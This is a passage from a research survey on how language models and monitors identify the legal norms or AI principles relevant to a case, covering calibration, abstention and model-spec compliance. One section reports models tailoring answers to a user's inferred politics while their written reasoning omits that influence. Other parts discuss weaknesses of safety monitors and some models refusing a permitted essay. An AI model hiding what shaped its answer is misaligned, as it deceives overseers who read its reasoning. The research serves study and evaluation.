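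All of these tests have to allow for chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to identical prompts, and argues that this is one reason existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Researchers can reduce the problem by running each version several times and comparing the effect of the edit with the variation between identical runs.

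### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more practical approach. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They had five other models act as observers. Each saw a question and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to a question that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. With $A_0$ for the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ for their accuracy with it, the score is

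$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 0.3.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' errors. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that an outsider lacks. This is the best evidence that written explanations are worth reading, though most of the errors remained.

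In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who checked only the first answer would have found a relevant principle and a decision consistent with it.

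### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor AI systems often read it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, tested whether this reasoning shows when a model decides to tailor its answer to the user. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it comes either in the user's message or through a tool the model calls.

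They counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without this evidence. Let $f$ be the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and $v$ the share of those answers for which the reasoning records the decision to follow it. The share of all answers that follow the preference without any record of the decision is

$$u = f(1 - v)$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40% of them, $u$ is 30%.

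The reasoning of all 15 open-weight models, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-5.6-Luna found a recorded decision more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, whose judgments the study reports, but the main pattern was the same with both.

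The models in the study weren't asked to cite norms, so the results can't show how often a cited norm covers for another influence. But an assistant that reads a customer's emails before giving advice is in a similar position to these models. In its reasoning, it could cite a principle of impartiality and leave out the political preference that shaped the answer, and a reviewer who checked only the cited principle would have no reason to look for that preference.

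Instructions in the system prompt did not reliably help. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between tools and user messages by at most 7 percentage points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference for seven of the 15 models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because unrecorded decisions became more common when the preference came in the user's message, rather than rarer when it came through a tool.

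## Confidence, abstention and unfamiliar norms

A detector that makes mistakes can still be useful if its confidence shows where the mistakes are likely to be. A reviewer could then accept the confident answers and check the rest. She would have had a reason to look into Article 5 if the model that overlooked K.I.'s detention had given it a probability of 0.45, but not if the probability had been 0.02.

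### Calibration and selective prediction

A detector is well calibrated if a fraction $p$ of all its predictions with confidence $p$ are correct, the definition used in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026). For example, if a calibrated detector names 100 norms, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are relevant.

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstaining, which leaves the decision to a person. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the detector answers question $i$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $l_i$ be 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For $n$ questions, coverage $C$ is the share it answers, and risk $R$ is the error rate among those answers:

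$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i l_i\, g_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Raising the threshold usually lowers both. In this invented example, a detector decides whether one norm is relevant to each of 1,000 cases.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases left to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 800 | 54 | 6.8% | 200 |
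| 0.90 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 400 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 600 |

The first 200 cases the reviewer takes over contain 76 errors, the next 200 contain 36, and the 200 after that contain 12, so at some point her time is better spent on other work.

Selective prediction requires confidence scores that are lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which is different from calibration. A detector that gave every answer in this example a confidence of 0.87 would be perfectly calibrated, since 87% of its answers are right, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A detector that gave 0.99 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones would be badly overconfident, but discarding answers below 0.97 would remove every error.

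### Which confidence scores worked in Strasbourg

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on European Court of Human Rights cases in *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (September 2024). They ran all 80 combinations of five BERT-type models, four training methods and four confidence measures on allegation prediction and two violation tasks. They used 14 Articles instead of LexGLUE's ten and treated each as a separate yes-or-no question.

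The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other three use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model ten times on the same case with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If the ten results differ, confidence is low.

One of their scores, refinement, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the results for allegation prediction with ordinary training. The dropout column uses BALD, a measure of disagreement between the runs.

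| Model | Macro-F1 | Refinement, plain probability | Refinement, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (general text) | 61.3 | 0.186 | 0.134 |
| InCaseLawBERT (US and Indian law) | 61.7 | 0.172 | 0.119 |
| LegalBERT | 62.4 | 0.173 | 0.110 |
| LexLM-base (law of several countries) | 61.4 | 0.199 | 0.129 |
| LexLM-large | 64.3 | 0.177 | 0.120 |

Dropout clearly helped. Across all models and training methods, refinement (lower is better) averaged 0.21 with the plain probability and 0.13 with BALD, which uses dropout. But BALD requires ten runs for every case, and a wrong prediction still gets a higher confidence ranking than a randomly chosen right one about one time in eight.

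Changing the training helped less than Santosh and colleagues suggest. They recommend penalising wrong predictions that are more confident than right ones, and say that this improved every selective score on every task. Their detailed results for allegation prediction don't support that claim. Averaged over all models and confidence measures, refinement (lower is better) was 0.138 with ordinary training and 0.144 with the penalty. It was 0.153 when the model had an explicit option to abstain, and 0.168 when training penalised the gap between confidence and accuracy.

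They also conclude that legal pretraining makes confidence more reliable, but that too much Strasbourg text in the pretraining data makes it less so, perhaps because the model picks up the quirks of the court's documents early on. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak, since LegalBERT, which had the largest share of Strasbourg text, has the best dropout score in the table.

### Asking a model how sure it is

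Users of prompted models often can't see the models' probabilities and have to ask for a confidence rating. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 leading models and scored each rating by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the correct odds. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

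Chatbots show the same problem on legal questions. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Meta AI reached a wrong legal conclusion while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 31.7% of all cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. These figures mix accuracy with calibration, since the figure for a chatbot that always rated its confidence at 10 would equal its error rate.

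### Articles absent from the training data

All of this assumes that the detector has learned the norm in question. An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of outputs and can't name an Article outside that set. In February 2023, Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair tried to remove this limit in *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification*. They gave the model the text of an Article along with the facts and asked whether the applicant had alleged a violation of it. The model compares each sentence of the facts with each sentence of the Article, so in principle it can handle an Article that was not in its training data.

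Reading the text helped slightly on familiar Articles, raising macro-F1 for allegations from 72.0 to 74.1. To test unfamiliar ones, the team split LexGLUE's ten Articles into two groups of five, trained the model on one group and tested it on the other.

| Macro-F1 for allegations | Trained on Articles 2, 6, 8, 9 and property | Trained on Articles 3, 5, 10, 11 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles seen in training | 73.5 | 70.3 |
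| Unseen Articles | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Unseen Articles, best result with their text available in training | 13.9 | 22.5 |

A score of 7.3 is well below what a detector would get by naming all five unseen Articles in every case. At the frequencies in the training data, that detector would score about 17 in the first column and 28 in the second. Unless the model's "yes" answers were worse than random, it must have answered "no" almost every time to score so low. A reviewer would have seen a list with no unfamiliar norms on it and nothing to indicate a problem.

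The last row comes from a method that included the text of the unseen Articles in training, paired with case facts but without the answers. To teach the model a general skill of matching facts to rules, the method used a discriminator, like those used against shortcuts, that trained the model not to reveal which Article it was processing. Scores nearly doubled for one group of unseen Articles and more than doubled for the other, but stayed below the scores from naming every Article.

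Training transferred better between related Articles. For predicting violations of the right to property, the best macro-F1 was 62.4 after training on the Articles on fair trial and private life, and 43.5 after training on those on the right to life, torture and liberty. These scores apparently average over "yes" and "no" answers for a single Article, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

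Modern language models have a large advantage here, because their training data includes the Convention and much writing about it. Even GPT-3.5 did far better on LexGLUE's ten Articles without any solved examples. But this advantage may disappear for a rule written last month. The 2023 test may also have been contaminated, because its model used LegalBERT to read sentences, and LegalBERT had been pretrained on Strasbourg decisions that may have included test cases.

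### Familiar law in place of the right law

A model trained on a great deal of law can make the opposite mistake and apply the law most familiar to it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake using China's Civil Code, which replaced several older statutes in 2021. The old law generally still governs disputes about events before 2021, and which law applies can decide a case. For example, the Code lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place, while the earlier Succession Law allowed this only for descendants of a dead child.

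The dataset contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied. The score is the number of provisions that the model and the court both named in the same version, divided by the number that either named. Results are averages over four runs, each using 100 cases from each half. The last column shows the results when the instructions included a reminder to consider when events took place and whether the law applied retroactively, without saying which law to choose.

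| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Ignorance of the old law doesn't explain the gap. The nine models correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about when each law applies. Newer models did better, but the gap remained. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 0.41 on old-law cases, and its score fell to 0.33 with more reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32.

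As with the amended Thai statutes, a reviewer can often use the wrong version to find the right one, but only if she knows there is something to look for.

Confidence may not warn her. On four models that they could run themselves, Huang and colleagues measured how spread out the model's probabilities for the next word were at the points where its reasoning mentioned a law or its period of validity. The measure is entropy:

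$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of word $v$, and a higher $H$ means more uncertainty. With the fuller of two hints, which also summarised the rules on retroactivity, Qwen3-30B's score on old-law cases rose from 0.02 to 0.45, and its entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.46. The other three models also became more accurate and less certain. All four had been most certain under the prompt that produced the most errors. This compares prompts, so it doesn't show whether entropy could identify the wrong answers under any one prompt.

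### When the right answer is not on the list

A detector with a fixed list of norms sometimes faces a case whose relevant norm isn't on the list. It should then name nothing, but it may name the closest norm instead. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of questions in which a model reads a passage from an American judgment and picks which of five statements describes what a cited case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the correct statement in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar one from another case.

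The study compared six ordinary language models with four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The table shows six of the ten models, including the decision models Jev and pplx-decider.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions (%) | Picked a statement when none was right (%) | Chose "none" when one was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
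| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |
| pplx-decider | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| Jev | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |

Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate on the original questions, but pplx-decider answered far more often when it should have abstained. Measuring ordinary accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Jev was the most cautious, but it also rejected a quarter of the right answers. The language models were mostly small, inexpensive models on their lowest reasoning setting, so the largest models might do better.

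Asking for a confidence rating gave little warning that a model had picked a statement when none was right. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna made this error in 60% of the cases where no statement was right, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Good calibration didn't prevent the error either. After training on Jev's probabilities, the small open model Qwen3-8B had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only 0.025, but it still picked a statement in 31% of the cases where none was right.

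Requiring two models to agree worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong picks fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right statement was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this difference for legal research.

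### The same mistake every time

Another common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, give a reason to distrust this. They tested eight models, though not every model on every topic, on 225 questions about whether a person or claim qualified under written rules. The hardest rules had exceptions to exceptions. In an invented law on spacecraft crews, applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence ($A$). People aged 60 or over are exempt ($B$), except on orbital missions ($C$). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless ($D$). An applicant therefore meets this requirement when

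$$A \lor (B \land \lnot C) \lor D$$

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through $D$. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant on every run, apparently treating the veterans' exemption as dependent on age. In March 2026, it answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft questions correctly. Simpson and colleagues repeated the seven it missed ten times each, and it gave the wrong answer all 70 times. Agreement between runs would therefore have indicated complete confidence in these wrong answers. Simpson and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence in any other way.

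By April, the model of the same name got 67 of the 68 right. GPT-5.4's errors on insurance questions also fell from two to none. These improvements mean that a reviewer can't assume a detector still performs as it did in a test a month earlier.

Simpson and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Opus to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from none to 20, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. On 20 harder insurance questions written for the April tests, three of four model configurations, from two different companies, gave the same wrong answer to one question. Checking those models for agreement would not have caught the error.

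The authors work for Aethis, whose rule engine competes with the models in these tests, and they wrote many of the questions after seeing where models failed. But other work supports the general finding. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) found that models have more trouble with nested exceptions than with simple rules, even when the texts are equally long.

These tests supplied the rules and asked for a decision, so they measure how well models apply rules, not how well they identify the relevant ones. Exceptions still matter for a detector, because if it wrongly decides that an exception settles the matter, it may drop the norm from its list. For example, it might drop the quiet-hours rule because of a burst pipe. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to combine several rules, includes cases where models reversed an exception and cases where they failed to recall a rule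 that the answer depended on.

### Why a confident omission is hard to catch

When a detector lists a norm with a confidence of 0.55, the reviewer sees that it is uncertain and settles the question by reading for a few minutes. But when the detector confidently leaves a norm out, nothing on the list prompts her to check it.

Showing a reviewer the probability of every norm would be of limited help in finding the ones a detector missed. Suppose a well-calibrated detector decides whether each of ten Articles is relevant to each of 1,000 cases, and the Article is relevant in 1,440 of these 10,000 decisions, as in LexGLUE's test set. In 8,000 of the decisions, the detector gives the Article a probability of about 0.01. About 80 of those Articles would be relevant, or one in 18 of all the relevant ones. The reviewer would have to check about 100 omissions to find each miss, and because their probabilities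 are all about the same, she could not use them to decide which to check first. False alarms would be easier to find. If the detector also named 400 norms with a confidence of about 0.6, she would find one false alarm for every two or three norms she checked.

Selective prediction can make this worse. In the Strasbourg study, confidence was the probability of whichever answer the model gave, so an Article with a probability of 0.01 counted as a "no" with 99% confidence. A threshold on that figure sends the reviewer the doubtful cases but not the Articles the model confidently missed. The study's scores combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show how many relevant Articles would be lost this way.

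Conformal risk control uses labeled cases to set the probability above which a detector names a norm. It sets this threshold low enough to keep the average share of relevant norms the detector misses below a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) tested the method on photographs containing up to 80 kinds of object. With 4,000 labeled photographs and a limit of 10%, the detector missed 9.96% of the objects on average. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labeled ones, and because it is an average, a detector could meet it while missing a rare norm every time. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) also notes, citing earlier research, that longer lists do not necessarily lead to better decisions by the people who read them. Lowering the threshold cannot recover a norm that is missing from the detector's list of possible answers, because the detector assigns it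 no probability.

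## How AI assistants and their monitors pick out relevant principles

The principles that govern AI assistants come from documents their developers write. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* defines a model specification, or model spec, as a document that describes how a model is intended to behave. Some developers call theirs a constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, contains absolute prohibitions, defaults for cases where the user has stated no preference, and advice for borderline cases. Developers use these documents to train assistants and judge their behavior.

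Either purpose requires a way to match a conversation with the relevant principles, but several of the best-known methods don't require a model to find them.

### Drawing a principle at random

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases of Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a set of harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer against one principle picked at random from the constitution, and the first model rewrites its answer. After several rounds, each with a new random principle, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, that model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better follows another random principle. The judge's choices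 become the reward for reinforcement learning.

No step checks whether the randomly drawn principle applies to the request. If a request implicates two of 50 principles, a single draw picks one of them 4% of the time, and four draws miss both 85% of the time. These misses do less harm because some of the original principles are very broad. One covers toxic, racist and sexist answers as well as any that encourage illegal, violent or unethical behaviour, so it fits most harmful requests. Still, the method gives a model no practice in identifying the relevant principle.

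### Training a model to recall the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that does aim at this. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models, starting from a model with no safety training:

1. Developers sort prompts into safety categories and add the policy text for the category to each prompt.
2. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning about the policy and then answers.
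3. A reward model that can read the policies filters the results. The developers delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains.
4. Reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, improves the reasoning further.

The policy text is absent during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to produce it from memory. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it and finds a question about untraceable payments for a pornographic website. It considers whether running such a site is illegal, decides that the relevant policy is the one on facilitating wrongdoing because the user wants to hide from the police, and refuses.

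That is a fairly hard case of norm identification. But in the training examples, the category label had already determined the relevant policy. Later versions of the method also select policies by category. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger model receives each prompt with the policies for that prompt's class and writes the reasoning that a weaker model learns from. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) also uses a separate specification for each category of hazard, such as violent crime.

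*STAR-1* (2025) sorts 41,000 harmful instructions into one or more of eight categories, each with its own policy. A request for help with a deceptive email to steal banking details goes under privacy and personal data, but a reviewer would also want to know that it involves fraud. If the label covers only privacy, a model trained on the example learns to identify only the privacy issue.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and the other models compared, and it refused harmless requests less often. A model can refuse correctly while recalling the wrong policy, so these results don't measure how well o1 finds the right one.

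### Classifiers that read the policy

A monitor can also read the policy when it makes a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models of this kind. A developer supplies a policy, and the model reasons about whether a message or an answer falls under it. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test with several policies in the prompt at once. A model gets credit for a text only if its labels match the reference labels for every policy.

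| Model | Right on every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no training for this task) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no training for this task) | 32.1% |

These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a model scores only if it is right on all of them. If a model is right on each policy with probability $a$, and its errors on $k$ policies are independent, it is right on all of them with probability $a^k$. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy if there were five, and about 93% if there were ten. The labels also record only whether content falls under a policy, so a message that nearly violates one presumably gets the same label as an unrelated message, even though a reviewer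 would want to hear about the near-violation.

Reading policies with a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so OpenAI first runs smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its Safety Reasoner should assess. The Safety Reasoner is the better model, but it never assesses content that the classifiers pass over. OpenAI also warns that the safeguard models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given, so reviewers should check that any rule cited there exists.

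### A critic that names principles

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train assistants to check their own drafts against principles they have never seen before. The assistant receives a list of principles and writes a draft. It then lists the principles that a revision could meaningfully improve on and decides whether to keep or revise the draft. It does all of this in one response, which leaves a record people can read.

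This record comes closer to a list of relevant norms than anything else here, but it can omit principles that the draft already follows well, because the critic looks for improvements. For example, if the assistant asked permission before it used a customer's saved card, the critic may not mention the principle on spending, although a reviewer would want to check it.

The training also doesn't reward naming the right principles. Each training prompt comes with 8 to 15 principles, sampled from a pool of 125. The model first learns the format from critiques written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for keeping the format, for drafts that are no worse than the original model's, and for revisions that a judge prefers to the drafts. A critique that names the wrong principle isn't penalized if the judge still prefers the revision. Bell, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they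 can't rule out final answers that are unfaithful to the reasoning before them.

The method works well for getting models to follow principles. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the trained models' answers to those of the same models with the principles placed in the prompt. The trained models also cited a principle as the reason for 91% of their refusals, up from 81%, but nobody checked whether it was the right principle.

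The trained models revised their drafts more than 90% of the time on the test prompts, which were chosen to be difficult. If a critic finds something to improve in nearly every draft, its findings are of little use to a reviewer deciding which conversations need attention.

### Principles as rules with conditions

Testing whether a model finds the relevant principles would be easier if each principle specified when it applies. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites OpenAI's Model Spec as 405 rules of this kind. Each rule has a precondition (when it applies), a postcondition (what the assistant must then do) and an authority level, because some parts of the Model Spec override others.

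One rule applies when the user wants a text transformed, and it requires the assistant to leave alone whatever the user didn't ask it to change. Another requires code meant for use to run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in code with a syntax error and asks the assistant only to add explanatory comments. Both rules apply, and the assistant can either fix the error, which the user didn't ask for, or return code that doesn't run.

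Xie, Pawagi and colleagues were looking for such conflicts. Two rules $i$ and $j$ at the same authority level are inconsistent if some situation $s$ meets both preconditions and no response can satisfy both postconditions:

$$\exists s:\; P_i(s) \land P_j(s) \land \text{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s),\, Q_j(s)\big)$$

A model reported 13 conflicts between rules, and the team confirmed five. The model had to explain why both rules applied to a concrete situation, so the exercise is a small test of whether it could recognise applicable rules. But a report can go unconfirmed even when the model is right that both rules apply, for instance because an example elsewhere in the document resolves the conflict.

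The same format would allow a direct test. For a conversation $s$, the rules that apply are

$$N(s) = \{\, r : P_r(s) \,\}$$

Researchers could compare the detector's list with one made by experts who go through the preconditions. The list of relevant rules would be somewhat longer than $N(s)$, so the experts would also have to mark preconditions that someone needs to think about before ruling out, as with the burst pipe.

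Some rules would be useless in such a test. For example, one clause of the Model Spec requires the assistant to follow all applicable instructions, which applies in practically every conversation. A reviewer would learn nothing from seeing a detector correctly name that clause each time.

### Direct evidence on naming the right principle

No published study seems to have compared the principles a model identifies as relevant to an assistant's conversations with a list that people drew up independently. In most tests of whether assistants comply with their principles, the relevant principles are chosen in advance.

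In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer limits the assistant to one haiku per response and a user asks for three to choose from, which tests whether the assistant puts the developer's instruction first. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

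Each conversation was written to test one known clause. The grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole Model Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case. Guo and Wolfe found that the note made grading more accurate, though they don't say by how much. This suggests that even a strong model with the full document doesn't always find the point at issue or read the clause as intended.

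Researchers could turn this dataset into a test of norm identification by hiding the clause and asking a model to name it. The test would measure how often the model misses the labeled clause, but not how often it names an irrelevant one, because each conversation is labeled with one clause and others may be relevant too.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how often a model names the right rule. They tested LPG, the guardrail that Li, Zhao and Xiao built to follow a supplied list of policies, by giving it a scenario and a list in which one clause governed the scenario and the others were decoys. LPG correctly gave the governing clause's position 91% to 95% of the time. When they replaced that clause with its opposite, so that it permitted what it had forbidden, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

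This failure is serious for a monitor that blocks violations, but less so for a detector of relevant norms, because a reviewer still has to read the permissive clause to learn that the conduct is allowed. However, the figure of 91% to 95% may overstate LPG's performance if the decoys were about other subjects and so were as easy to rule out as the random alternatives in the Saudi test.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues then built a test that requires a model to combine the rule with the facts. Each set has two rules and two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90, while one company keeps its data for 400 days and another deletes it after 30. The first company breaks the first rule and obeys the second, and the other company does the reverse, so a model can't work out the answer from the rule or the scenario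 alone. To pass, it must get all four combinations right, which guessing would achieve 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | All four right |
|---|---|
| Small judge model, one-word answer | 0% |
| LPG | 1.0% |
| Best classifier trained on this test's own data | 11.0% |
| Same judge model, reasoning step by step | 74.4% |

A model that ignores the rule gives the same answer about a company under both rules, so it gets exactly half of the combinations right and never a whole set. Scores near zero are therefore consistent with ignoring the rule. Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference, which suggests that a reviewer should avoid monitors that answer in one step, whatever their scores elsewhere. However, that result comes from a small model, one prompt and only 40 of the 200 sets.

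Scores on other benchmarks can be misleading because the vocabulary of a case can reveal the answer, as it did in the Strasbourg cases. The same team found that, on four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a simple word-counting model that never saw the policy could separate violations from compliant cases nearly as well as their own detector, or better.

### Judges who read the same document differently

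If several capable models read the same specification and disagree about what it requires, at least some of them would make poor detectors. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and serving the user's business. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve costs.

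Three models, each given the whole Model Spec, judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models to requests of this kind complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the answers non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The kappa for each pair of judges in this table is calculated from those rates and how often the two judges agreed.

| Judges | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
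| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

Kappa for the three judges together (Claude, o3 and Gemini) was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles, but in two of the three examples they print, the judges relied on different principles. In one, an assistant explained how a bank might assess loans. Claude checked whether the answer revealed proprietary information and found nothing wrong, while o3 classified it as financial advice without a disclaimer, which the Model Spec restricts. In the other, an assistant declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini defended the refusal, citing a principle that lets the assistant push back like a conscientious employee, while Claude objected to it, citing one that lets users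 transform their own texts.

A reviewer would want both principles in both cases. Pooling several models' lists would have given her both, even though the models' verdicts conflicted. Pooling would not help where all the models overlook the same principle. All five of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, apparently out of concern for accuracy. Under the Model Spec, they should also present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and the refusals alone don't show whether the models weighed that principle or missed it.

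The requests were designed to be hard, so judges would probably agree more on ordinary ones, though perhaps not by much. He et al. asked five open-weight models whether chatbots' answers in 1,000 real conversations with people complied with each of 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

Requiring all five models to agree is a strict standard. If each model independently departed from a shared answer 13% of the time, at least one would disagree in half of the conversations. Disagreement was much more common for two of the rules, occurring in more than 85% of conversations, which corresponds to each model departing about a third of the time. One of these rules requires answers to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires them to show a desire solely for humanity's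 benefit.

Models could easily split on these. Suppose somebody asks for a pasta recipe. One model labels the recipe compliant because it treats nobody unfairly, and another labels it noncompliant because it never mentions equality. The disagreement is really about whether the rule is relevant, which a question about compliance gives the models no good way to express. He and colleagues reduced the disagreement by telling all the models to interpret the rules in the same way, for example broadly or narrowly. Asking first whether the rule was relevant to the conversation might have reduced it further.

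Judges also differ in strictness. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested 16 models on more than 100 statements from their developers' specifications, using each developer's own model as a judge, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and both slightly favoured their own answers under their own developer's specification. A monitor from the same company as the assistant may therefore be slightly too lenient.

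### Does the legal evidence carry over?

Direct evidence is scarce, so the legal results may seem a useful substitute. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that alignment and jurisprudence have the same structure. A judge uses statutes and past decisions to rule on a new case, much as a model uses its training data and principles to answer a new prompt. When several answers fit these sources, both need values to choose between them.

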